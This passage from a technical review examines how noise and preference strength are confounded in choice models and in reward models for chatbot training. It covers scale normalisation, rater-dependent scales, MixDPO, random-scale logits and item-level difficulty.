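Once the analyst has accepted the proportional version, there is still a decision about which group's scale to fix at 1. The fit is the same either way, but the software prints the weights of the baseline group, and those of any other group are these multiplied by its relative scale. Most readers look only at the printed weights and their significance. Davis and colleagues show how misleading this can be, using the same simulated groups. (In the data, the noise had a multiplier of 4.5 for A and 8 for B, so the estimates are much smaller than the true weights.)

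| Feature | True weight in A | True weight in B | Estimate with A as baseline | Estimate with B as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12, significant | 0.04, not significant |
| X2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.12, significant | −0.04, not significant |
| X3 | 2 | 1 | 0.43, significant | 0.14, significant |
| X4 | −2 | −1 | −0.41, significant | −0.13, significant |

An analyst who used group A as the baseline would report that everyone cares about all four features and that group B is just less consistent. Two of the features no longer appear to matter if the analyst uses group B as the baseline instead.

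A survey of 318 people gave a more extreme result. It asked how a developer should compensate for damage to marine wildlife, for example by protecting birds in Western Australia, Queensland, New Zealand or China. As a demonstration, Davis and colleagues treated 68 people who seemed to have answered at random as a separate group. The test still did not reject equal preferences, with a statistic of 8.34 against a threshold of 9.49. This happened because the model gave the 68 people a scale of about 0.00000002, which makes every weight practically zero, and any set of preferences predicts random answers when the scale is that small.

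The danger also arises when people don't answer at random. In another survey, 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile chose the most and the least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. A model with two hidden groups put 25% of them in a more consistent group. Three of the six estimated weights were significant when that group's "most important" choices were the baseline, but none was when the baseline was the other group's "least important" choices. The log-likelihood was −855.25 in both cases.

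The precision of the scale estimate matters more here than how small the scale is. In two further simulations, the second group's estimated scale was a little over a fifth of the first group's in both. All four weights remained significant after rescaling in the simulation where the log of the scale was 4.07 standard errors from zero, but none did in the one where it was 3.32 standard errors from zero.

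But Davis and colleagues go too far when they take the loss of significance to mean that group B places no value on X1 and X2. This is true in their simulation, but it cannot follow from the fitted model, which assumes that the two groups' weights are proportional. If the scale is positive, a weight is zero in both groups or in neither. An insignificant rescaled weight shows that the analyst cannot say precisely how strongly the feature affects B's choices. A model fitted to B alone is a better way to learn whether B cares about the feature at all.

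Davis and colleagues sensibly advise analysts to state the scale of every group and to report the weights rescaled for each group, with their significance. They reviewed 15 papers that used models with hidden groups of different consistency, and none discussed whether rescaling would change the conclusions. When they checked three published analyses, rescaling made only marginal differences, so the omission is often harmless, but readers can't know this in advance. The journal version, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* (2019), repeats the warning about arbitrary normalisation and gives examples of papers that made this mistake.

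The equivalent for a reward model developer would be to report each rater group's scale and the number of comparisons it supplied, and to describe a reward model trained on that group alone. Otherwise a model that reflects the values of the most consistent raters might be taken to reflect everyone's.

### A reward model whose scale depends on the rater

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply a model of this kind to chatbots. All raters share one reward, a weighted sum of the features that a language model computes for each answer. The scale depends on what is known about the rater, such as age, education or experience with chatbots. Instead of an exponential, it is a linear function:

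α = z₀ + γ·z.

The term z₀ is an offset, a known function of the rater's characteristics with no coefficient to estimate. Without it, doubling γ and halving w would leave every prediction unchanged. For choices to distinguish γ from w, no weighted sum of the other scale features may reproduce the offset. This is a stronger condition than the one Liu and colleagues say is sufficient, which is that the offset is not always zero.

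Suppose z₀ is always 1 and z contains a separate yes-or-no feature for each age group. Each rater belongs to exactly one group, so these features also add up to 1. Larger coefficients on them can then double the scale for every rater, and halving the rewards cancels the change, so the offset does not fix the overall scale. A later assumption in the paper, that the choices carry independent information about w once γ is accounted for, rules this case out. Someone applying the method would have to make sure that their features satisfy it, for example by dropping one age group as a baseline.

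Unlike an exponential scale, a linear scale can also be negative. At a scale of zero, the rater guesses. At −1, with a reward gap of 1, the rater picks the better answer only 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe such raters as non-expert or even adversarial, and note that real data sets contain labels like this. Someone who confuses the two buttons would fit the description, but so would someone who sincerely wants the opposite of what most raters want. The model would reverse that person's votes and use them as evidence for the majority's reward.

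Another drawback of allowing negative scales is that the offset then determines the sign of the rewards, because reversing the sign of every scale and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If z₀ is a characteristic associated with choosing the worse answer, the model can fit the data only by reversing the signs of the rewards. This cannot happen with the exponential, because the baseline scale is fixed at +1.

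To fit the model, Liu and colleagues take one gradient step on w, then one on γ using the new w, and repeat. They prove that after T rounds with n comparisons, the squared error is, with high probability, at most

ρ^T b² + c log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n),

where ρ is less than 1, b measures how far the starting point may be from the truth, c is a constant and δ sets how small the chance of failure is. The left-hand term shrinks as training continues, and the other shrinks as data accumulate. The proof requires a start close to the true values and only a weak interaction between the scale features and the answer features, and a developer can't easily verify either. There is also a slip in the printed algorithm, which leaves the offset out of both gradients. Anyone who copies it would be fitting the version in which the data cannot separate w from γ. The supplement has the correct formulas.

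The main purpose of the paper is to attach a margin of error to each reward. The 95% confidence interval for an answer with features x is

estimated reward ± 1.96 × √(xᵀSx/n),

where S measures the uncertainty in the weights. It is the inverse of

I_ww − I_wγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γw.

Here I_ww is the information the choices would give about the weights if the scales were known. The other term is the information lost by having to estimate γ from the same choices. A model that estimates the scales therefore gives wider intervals for the weights than one that treats the same scales as known.

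In simulations with three reward weights and two scale coefficients, the intervals for the parameters contained the true values in 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of cases with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, respectively. Intervals for the rewards of particular answers contained the true values in 92% to 94% of cases in the smaller samples, and in close to 95% with 600 comparisons. The intervals were wide, with an average length of 2.55 with 200 comparisons and 1.26 with 600, although none of the true parameters was larger than 0.5. The simulated raters were also unusual, because half of them tended to pick the worse answer. Their scale was x + x³/2 + x²/3, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, and this is negative whenever x is negative.

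The real data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people in 75 countries scored answers from several chatbots. Liu and colleagues turned the scores for answers to opening prompts into 42,306 pairs, counting the higher-scored answer as the chosen one. The reward used 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022. The table shows some of the estimated scale coefficients.

| Rater characteristic | Coefficient | 95% interval |
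|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Located in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Because this scale is linear, the coefficients add to it instead of multiplying it. Their unit comes from the offset, which Liu and colleagues set to the first entry in the list of rater characteristics. If that entry is a characteristic rather than a constant, then 0.283 means 28% of that characteristic's effect. A rater in the baseline group on every characteristic would then also have a scale of zero, so the model would predict that this person chooses at random.

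I think the table's intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats all the pairs as independent, but each person supplied about 28 of them on average, and many of those reuse the same scores. Age is the same across all of a person's pairs, so the evidence about age comes from 1,500 people, not 42,306 observations. More fundamentally, the coefficients measure how well each group's choices agree with one shared reward. Older raters might be more careful, or their tastes might be closer to the sample average.

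The intervals for differences in reward seem to have the opposite fault. Liu and colleagues scored the answers of two chatbots, Zephyr-7B-beta and Dolly-v2-7B, to 805 prompts, and declared a tie whenever the interval for the difference included zero. For a film review, the scores were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183. For a Bloody Mary recipe, they were 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, so Zephyr won even though its recipe used tequila instead of vodka. Counting ties as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so it won only six more comparisons than it lost.

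The errors in the two scores are correlated because the same estimated weights produce both. Liu and colleagues compute these intervals by adding the two variances, assuming that the errors are independent because the answers come from different chatbots. But the comparison depends on the uncertainty in w·(x(A) − x(B)), where most of the error cancels if the two answers have similar features. Adding the variances then makes the interval too wide and the ties too frequent.

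Liu and colleagues also use the intervals to choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, where the system shows the user the top-scoring of N answers, a high score may be a fluke, especially for an answer unlike any in the training data. The pessimistic version picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower end, so it can choose a slightly lower score over a higher one with a larger margin of error. They prove that the rule's expected loss, compared with always knowing the best answer, falls in proportion to 1/√n. The loss also depends on how well the training data cover the kind of answer that is best.

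For the test, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, judged the answers that each rule selected.

| Number of answers | Highest score | Highest lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better each time, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also added it to three existing variants of best-of-N, which penalise unusual or short answers. Overall, it did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The paper doesn't report margins of error for these results. Both rules also did worse with 128 answers than with 40, so pessimism did not stop the selection from favouring answers that the reward model mistakenly scored too highly.

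Both columns use the same reward model with the same rater-dependent scale, so the gains are evidence for taking uncertainty into account when selecting answers. Finding out whether the varying scale itself helps would require running the same test against a reward model trained on the same pairs with α fixed at 1.

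## Why choices alone do not separate noise from preference

The heteroskedastic logit can estimate how the scale varies only because it assumes that people's values stay the same. Without that assumption, no number of choices can show whether raters are noisier on technical prompts or just care less about the answers.

### One free number for every prompt and every rater

Let g be a prompt, a rater or any other group of comparisons with its own rewards r_g and its own scale α_g. Within the group, the probability of choosing A over B is

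σ(α_g[r_g(A) − r_g(B)]).

Now multiply all the group's rewards by any positive number c, and divide its scale by c. The standardised gap becomes

(α_g/c) × [c·r_g(A) − c·r_g(B)] = α_g[r_g(A) − r_g(B)],

which is what it was before. Every choice probability in the group stays the same, so every possible data set is exactly as likely as it was, however large it is. A method that works only from choices therefore has no grounds for favouring one value of c over another, unless somebody builds those grounds in.

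With one scale for all comparisons, c is a single arbitrary number that sets the unit of reward. Here each group has its own c. If a developer gives a thousand prompts separate scales, a thousand arbitrary numbers determine how large a reward gap on one prompt is compared with a gap on another.

Choices still identify the order of the answers to a prompt and the ratio between any two reward gaps on that prompt. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two explanations that give a pair the same probability must also give it the same standardised gap. If the two explanations have scales α and α′ on a prompt, all their reward gaps on that prompt differ by the same factor, α/α′, which leaves the order and the ratios unchanged.

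Khorasani and colleagues note that noise and preference are confounded for prompts, and that many preference data sets have only one comparison per prompt, which is too few to identify that prompt's scale. They instead fit a single function of prompt features. They do not equate the result with the raters' noise, because it may reflect not only hard tasks or vague instructions but also other errors in the auxiliary chatbots they used to fit it.

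Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a similar result for reward models that give each answer both a mean and a standard deviation. Multiplying both by the same constant changes no preference probability. Their proposition uses one constant for the whole data set, which understates the problem. Since raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant could be different for every prompt. (Their remedy is to collect extra labels on the quality of single answers.)

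A normalisation can also hide the confound. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users, requires the reward weights to add up to 1, which makes the scale unique. Suppose the standardised effects of accuracy and warmth are 4 and 2 for one user, and 2 and 1 for another. Under this rule, both users have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, with scales of 6 and 3. The whole difference between them counts as noise, because the rule excludes the possibility that the first user cares twice as much about both.

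The confound is worst when every comparison has its own scale. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. If 56% of raters pick A, the gap in value could be 0.25 with a scale of 1, or 5 with a scale of 0.05. More votes on the same pair would only give a more precise estimate of the product of gap and scale. Xing also allows for a default, a tendency to pick an answer for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen. With a default, the same 56% could occur even if B were better by 1, given a scale of 1 and a default of 1.25 in favour of A.

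### Accuracy and warmth on technical prompts

In the earlier example, people valued accuracy at 2 per unit and warmth at 1. Answers to technical prompts differed only in accuracy, and answers in casual chat only in warmth. Suppose the developer also collects comparisons of warmth on technical prompts, and raters pick the warmer answer 56% of the time.

| Prompts | What differs | Raters picking the better answer | Standardised gap |
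|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | Warmth | 73% | 1 |
| Technical | Accuracy | 62% | 0.5 |
| Technical | Warmth | 56% | 0.25 |

In the new data, accuracy has twice the effect of warmth on technical prompts. The scale cancels out of that ratio, so one unit of accuracy is worth two units of warmth on those prompts.

But warmth has only a quarter of the effect on technical prompts that it has in chat. Raters may value it just as much but find it hard to judge in the middle of a long explanation, in which case the scale on technical prompts is 0.25, with a weight of 1 on warmth and 2 on accuracy. Or they may care less whether someone explains a compiler error warmly, in which case the scale could be 1, with a weight of 0.25 on warmth and 0.5 on accuracy. Any scale in between fits the choices equally well if the weights are adjusted to match.

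| Scale on technical prompts | Value of warmth there | Value of accuracy there | Good technical answers after training | Lead of the accurate answer about medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% | −0.5 |

Every row predicts the three observed percentages exactly. The fourth column shows how often the chatbot would give the more accurate of two technical answers after training with λ = 1, if it started out equally likely to give either. The last column covers the earlier example of the person who casually asks whether two medicines are safe together, using the value of warmth from chat and the value of accuracy from technical prompts.

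A developer could avoid the disagreement in the last column by carrying over the ratio of two to one instead. The accurate answer would then lead by 1 in every row. This assumes that people make the same trade-off in both settings, which is weaker than assuming equal values. But it does not help with the fourth column, because how hard to train on technical prompts depends on the size of the gaps there, not their ratio.

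Measuring more qualities, such as clarity, would help only partly. If their effects did not all shrink by the same proportion, the developer could rule out a difference in noise alone between the two settings. But if they all shrank to a quarter, the cause could be noise, or people could care a quarter as much about everything on technical prompts, perhaps because little depends on the answer.

### When the scale is a random draw

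Economists faced the same problem when they tried to estimate how much people differ in noise without recording anything that might explain the difference. They treated each person's scale as a draw from a distribution and estimated the distribution's spread. The table shows the main models. The effective weights are the ones that enter the logit formula, so they already include the scale.

| Model | Effective weights of person n | What varies between people |
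|---|---|---|
| Scaled logit | α_n·w | The scale |
| Mixed logit | w + d_n | The weights |
| Generalised multinomial logit | α_n·w + [m + (1 − m)α_n]·d_n | Both |

Here d_n lists the differences between the person's weights and the average weights. Analysts usually give it a normal distribution, although the mixed logit allows any distribution. The scale α_n usually has a log-normal distribution, which keeps it positive, with a mean of 1. The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how much the scale also stretches the personal differences, from fully when m is 0 to not at all when m is 1. To fit such a model, the analyst computes the probability of each person's whole sequence of choices for a given draw of d_n and α_n, then averages over many draws.

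Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, fitted all three to ten surveys in which people made hypothetical choices about genetic tests, Pap smears, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Each person made between 4 and 32 choices. One of their measures for comparing the models was BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for every extra parameter. A model with a random scale beat the mixed logit with normal weights in all ten surveys. The generalised model came first in seven and the scaled logit in three. (The abstract of the version in Marketing Science, published in 2010, reports the same result.)

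Their explanation is about people whose choices are either very consistent or very unpredictable. In one pizza survey, 328 people made 32 choices each. Twenty-four people always chose the pizza with fresh ingredients when the options differed in freshness, and 27 always chose the cheaper one. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because one quality decides the choice, as the first letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary. At the other extreme, about a third of the sample chose so unpredictably that the mixed logit often fit them worse than a coin toss would.

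A normal distribution makes both kinds of people very rare. A random scale produces them easily, since a high draw stretches all of a person's weights and a low one shrinks them all towards zero. If one of two identical services switches to fresh ingredients and charges $4 more, the generalised model predicts that 8% of people would almost certainly choose it, 5% would almost certainly not, and 14% would still have a roughly 50% chance of choosing it. The mixed logit predicts a roughly 50% chance for 8% of people and near certainty either way for practically nobody. In similar experiments, the two models' predictions of total demand were almost identical.

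Somebody who always picks the fresher pizza may be an unusually consistent chooser, or may be as noisy as anyone else and care a great deal about freshness. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in scale has the same effect on observed choices as a proportional difference in all the weights.

They also tested whether BIC can detect a random scale, and it was right in 68 of 80 simulated data sets. But in every simulation without a random scale, the weights followed a normal distribution. The test therefore shows that BIC can distinguish a normal distribution from the more stretched one that a random scale creates, but not that it can distinguish noise from tastes whose distribution has long tails.

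### The objection from flexible distributions

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argued in 2012 that trying to separate the two was misguided. Choices identify only the distribution of the effective weights. A mixed logit estimates that distribution directly, and if it lets the weights be correlated, it already covers the case where some people have larger weights on everything. Adding a separate random scale describes the same distribution in other terms. Any improvement in fit comes from multiplying two random quantities, which gives a more flexible shape than the analyst had allowed before.

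They illustrate this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, where a value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Distribution of the weights | Without a random scale | With a random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Log-normal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
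| Log-normal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

With normal weights, adding one parameter for scale improves the fit by 307 points. According to Hess and Rose, earlier researchers would have taken this as evidence of scale heterogeneity. With correlated log-normal weights, which fit better to begin with, adding the same parameter improves the fit by less than 3 points. Hess and Rose attribute even that gain to simulation error, because the two models in the bottom row are formally equivalent.

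The log of a product is a sum, so the logs of a person's effective weights on time and cost are log α + log w₁ and log α + log w₂. Because both contain log α, the effective weights are correlated even if w₁ and w₂ are unrelated, and the covariance of their logs then equals the variance of log α. The estimate of that variance is 3.4 in the uncorrelated model with a random scale, close to the covariance of 3.3 estimated in the correlated model without one. The two models fit the data equally well, but an analyst using the first would report that people differ greatly in noise, while an analyst using the second would report that people who care about time also tend to care about money.

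Attributing all the variation to scale can also distort the trade-offs. When Hess and Rose let only the scale vary, their model fit over 1,100 points better than an ordinary logit, but the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from 37.91 to 8.65 Danish kroner.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe what a scale parameter picks up. Energy programmes encourage people to buy efficient appliances by offering rebates and cheap loans. People who respond strongly to one offer may respond strongly to the other, but people who dislike debt will want the rebate and not the loan. People who choose inconsistently will respond weakly to both. An estimated correlation of 0.3 between the weights on the rebate and the loan combines all these effects, and the analyst cannot separate them using the choices alone. A model with ten weights has 45 such correlations.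 The usual form of the generalised model replaces them with a single parameter for the spread of the scale, which absorbs as much of the correlation as one number can.

Hess and Train also criticise Fiebig and colleagues for not applying the scale to the constants that represent a general liking for an option. Fiebig and colleagues left these constants unscaled because the estimates often became extremely large when they scaled them. But noisier choices would shrink the constants along with all the other coefficients, so a parameter that leaves them out does not measure noise, though it may be useful.

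Neither paper rejects every model of varying noise. Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the scale to observed features, as the heteroskedastic logit does, and models that estimate it using additional measurements. The reward model of Liu and colleagues falls under this exemption. It builds on the published article by Fiebig and colleagues, but its scale has no random part.

The exemption is limited. Hess and Rose warn that an observed feature can still pick up differences in preference that the model leaves out. In the example above, the developer can observe which prompts are technical, but the choices still fit both explanations.

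### Fit and parsimony

Those who favour a random scale can reply that a description can be useful even if it is not the only possible one. With ten normally distributed weights, a full mixed logit needs 55 parameters for the variances and covariances, while the scaled logit needs one for the spread of the scale. In the mobile phone survey, a scaled logit with 17 parameters beat a mixed logit with 45 by 176 points on BIC.

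Hess and Train accept that restricting the correlations can be sensible. They cite a 2013 comparison by Keane and Wasi, also on ten data sets, in which simpler patterns of correlation were often acceptable. But the best model differed from one data set to the next, so an analyst can't know in advance which restriction is safe. A better fit also doesn't always make much difference to the results. In the abstract of *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, Greene and Hensher report that a random scale improved on the standard mixed logit, but that leaving it out may have little effect on estimates of price sensitivity or willingness to pay.

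This defence is reasonable for someone forecasting pizza sales, who needs only the effective weights. It is much weaker for a reward model, whose developer wants to know how much people value each quality and will act on the answer. A compact description of scale multiplied by weight describes only the result of that multiplication, so its compactness is no evidence about either factor.

### MixDPO

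Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought the random scale to chatbot training. The ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(λD), where D is the value of log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer minus its value for the rejected one. MixDPO replaces λ with a random scale α and averages over its distribution:

loss = −log E[σ(αD)].

Training adjusts the distribution of α along with the chatbot. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, estimating the average from 16 random draws at each step, and a gamma distribution, which gives an exact formula for the average. They used three sets of comparisons: PRISM, Community Alignment, which has about 3,200 raters (before the restriction to English), and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), which has about 115. The chatbots were two small open models. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers to 425 test prompts per data set, and the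 table shows how often it chose the trained chatbot's answer over the answer from the same chatbot before preference training.

| Chatbot | Data | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | HH | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PRISM | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
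| Llama-3.2-1B | Community Alignment | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did better than DPO every time, but only its gain for Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The gamma version had two significant gains, both with Pythia, and two significant losses, both on HH.

The paper's appendix gives reasons for caution about these gains. It reports a fuller set of results in which DPO's win rate for Pythia on PRISM is 58.7%, not 51.1%. That difference of nearly 8 points for the same method is almost as large as the gains themselves. The appendix also includes versions in which α is random but its distribution stays fixed at the starting values. Learning the distribution beat these versions in only 7 of 12 comparisons at the learning rate Imai and colleagues recommend. They also ran DPO only with λ = 0.1, while the average of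 α could change during training, so part of any gain may come from a better average multiplier.

### What a fresh draw for each comparison can show

MixDPO takes a separate draw for each comparison, whereas the economists' mixed logit uses one draw for all of a person's choices.

Averaged over α, the choice probability E[σ(αD)] depends only on D, so it is another S-shaped curve that replaces the logistic one. A rater with scale α picks the better answer when D + e/α is positive, where e is a logistic random term. If α is drawn afresh each time, e/α is a single random term with longer tails than e. A population whose consistency changes from one comparison to the next therefore has the same choice probabilities as one in which everyone's noise always comes from the same long-tailed distribution.

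A second choice by the same person would help to tell these apart. In the earlier pool, half the raters have a scale of 4 and half have a scale of 0.25. If each rater makes two comparisons with a gap of 1, 77% pick the better answer on each comparison. If the scale belongs to the person, 64% get both right, because raters with a scale of 4 nearly always do. If everyone draws a new scale for each comparison, 60% get both right. MixDPO's loss treats comparisons separately and so discards this evidence, although PRISM contains many choices by each rater. Fiebig and colleagues made a similar point about their own models, that an analyst who sees only one choice per person cannot expect to identify systematic differences between people.

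*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports that when raters differ, pairwise preferences alone do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and the data must include rankings of three or more answers. In isolated comparisons, for example, if 73% of choices favour A, every rater could be picking A 73% of the time, or 73% of raters could always pick it and 27% never.

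Imai and colleagues nevertheless treat the variance of α as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a data set. Under the gamma version, the variance fell quickly on HH and stayed higher on the other two data sets, which fits their expectation that HH is more uniform. But the variance can at best measure how far the choice curve departs from the logistic shape. Stray clicks, missing considerations and disagreement about what makes a good answer could all flatten the curve in much the same way.

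Even the shape of the curve is hard to learn from one comparison per prompt. A 77% split corresponds to a D of 1 on the mixed pool's curve and 1.22 on the logistic curve, and a flexible chatbot can produce either value. The variance after training then depends partly on whatever constrains D, such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

The variance of α also depends on its unit. Doubling every draw of α and halving every D leaves the loss unchanged but quadruples the variance. On HH, the mean of α was lower as well, so some of the difference in variance between data sets may only reflect different units. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove this dependence.

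MixDPO may still be a good way to train a chatbot, whether or not it measures anyone's preferences. It discounts surprising labels, which could well work better on messy data even if raters don't really differ in noise. With the logistic loss and α = 1, the size of the gradient on D rises from 0.5 when the two answers are level to 0.98 when the chosen answer trails by 4. On the curve for the mixed pool, it falls from 1.06 to 0.18 over the same range, because a label that surprising probably came from a noisy rater.

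### Inferring the preferences of irrational agents

The confound between scale and reward is a special case of a wider problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. A logit with scale α is one example. An observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the person's behaviour.

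Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. If the 73 raters who picked the sympathetic reply had done so purely out of habit, their votes would be compatible with any values. Watching them in more situations would not help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what a person would do in every situation.

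Preferring simple explanations does not exclude the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They consider someone who wants nothing and behaves as they do regardless, someone perfectly rational who wants only to do exactly what they are doing, and someone perfectly anti-rational who wants the opposite. Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a program that reproduces the behaviour, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. If a sensible explanation exists, reversing the signs of both its planner and its rewards gives another that is about equally simple and has the opposite values.

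The rest of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also concede that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that their theorem is false in some contrived languages. But the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it arises even if the sensible explanation is the simplest.

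This reversal has already come up in the reward model of Liu and colleagues. An exponential scale prevents it, but only by assuming that people pick the better answer more often than the worse one. Few people would dispute that assumption, but the choices cannot confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because people routinely judge what others want and often agree about it.

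Once a developer assumes a logit with a positive scale, much less remains undetermined. For each group that has its own rewards, only a multiplier and the zero point are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann regard a positive multiplier as harmless because it doesn't change which option is best. This is true for one person with one reward function, but not when each prompt or rater has a separate multiplier and the developer has to weigh their rewards against one another.

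One such assumption is that warmth is worth the same on every prompt. Using other evidence, such as how long raters hesitate, would still require assumptions, because hesitation is behaviour too. But an assumption about how hesitation relates to difficulty may be easier to check than one about how much people value warmth when they ask about a compiler error.

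## Noise that changes with the item

A comparison can be hard because of the prompt, one of the answers, or the way the two answers differ. If a request is very vague, any two replies to it are hard to compare. A forty-page proof is hard to judge against any other answer. Two short answers may each be easy to judge alone but hard to compare, because one is more accurate and the other is kinder. A reward model with a fixed scale still ranks the replies to the vague request correctly, but it can get the order wrong in the other two cases.

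### Prompt, answer or pair

| Source of the noise | Probability of choosing A over B | Order of answers under a fixed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt x | σ(α_x[r(A) − r(B)]) | Correct |
| Single answers | σ([r(A) − r(B)] / √((v(A)² + v(B)²)/2)) | Can be wrong |
| Pair | σ(α_AB[r(A) − r(B)]) | Can be wrong |

The formula for single answers is the one that Sun proposed, in which v measures how hard an answer is to judge.

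Suppose raters compare answers A and B with the same reference answer. A is worth 1.0 more than the reference, but it is long and technical, so the scale of that comparison is only 0.5. B is worth 0.6 more and is easy to check, so its scale is 2. Sun's formula implies that the scale for comparing A directly with B is close to 0.5, because nearly all the difficulty comes from A.

| Comparison | True gap | Scale | Raters picking the better answer | Gap inferred with α = 1 |
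|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and the reference | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| B and the reference | 0.6 | 2 | 77% | 1.2 |
| A and B | 0.4 | about 0.5 | 55% | 0.2 |

If the training data contain only comparisons with the reference, the reward model scores B above A by 0.7, although A is better.

Adding direct comparisons of A and B may not help. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their share of wins. B wins 61% of its comparisons and A wins 59%, so B still comes first. If the direct comparison appears twice as often as each of the other two, A moves ahead, winning 57% of its comparisons to B's 56%. The ranking therefore depends on how often the developer collected each pair.

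More generally, when an answer is hard to judge, its score moves towards the score of whatever raters compared it with. Good answers that are hard to check therefore score too low, and bad ones score too high. A subtly flawed proof worth 1.0 less than the reference would score −0.5 at a scale of 0.5, while an obviously weak answer worth only 0.6 less would score −1.2 at a scale of 2.

Noise that depends on the pair can cause the same errors, but the better answer still wins a majority of votes in every pair, as long as the scale is positive. A developer with many votes on every pair could therefore recover the order of the answers by counting majorities, but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

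With noise from single answers, the sizes may be recoverable too, but only from a lot of data. A prompt with n answers has 2n − 2 unknown quantities (a reward and a v for each answer, minus the arbitrary zero and unit) and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it needs at least four answers to have as many pairs as unknowns. Real data sets have far fewer answers per prompt. When Khorasani and colleagues checked their training data, all but one of the 6,765 prompts from HelpSteer2 had a single pair of answers, as did 22,112 of the 22,756 from HelpSteer3. Estimating difficulty from such data requires pooling similar prompts, which takes some idea of what makes a comparison hard.

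### How choice researchers measure difficulty

Researchers who run choice surveys write the questions themselves, so they know how complicated each one is. Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity, and Consumer Behavior*, built the complexity of the decision into a random utility model. Their measure was entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely to be chosen:

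H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of choosing each option. Two evenly matched options give an entropy of 0.69, and three give 1.10. If one of two options wins 98% of the time, the entropy is only about 0.1.

The same two researchers had found evidence in 1997 that complexity changes how much choices vary but does not change the taste weights. The heteroskedastic logit assumes this too, but as with the technical prompts, such evidence cannot rule out that all the weights shrank by the same proportion.

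Entropy is less useful for reward models than for surveys. When every choice has two options, entropy depends only on the standardised gap between them, so making the scale a function of entropy only replaces the logistic curve with a different S-shaped curve. Entropy cannot show that one prompt is harder than another when both prompts have the same split of votes.

Other measures use the make-up of the options. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, related the consistency of people's choices to the number of options and attributes and to the spread of the attributes. They found that both the amount of information and its arrangement affected consistency. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, gave different people surveys that varied in length and in the number of options per question, and let the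 scale of a heteroskedastic logit depend on both.

All these measures stand in for how hard the person found the choice, which researchers usually don't observe. In the survey in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, people therefore rated the difficulty of each choice they made.

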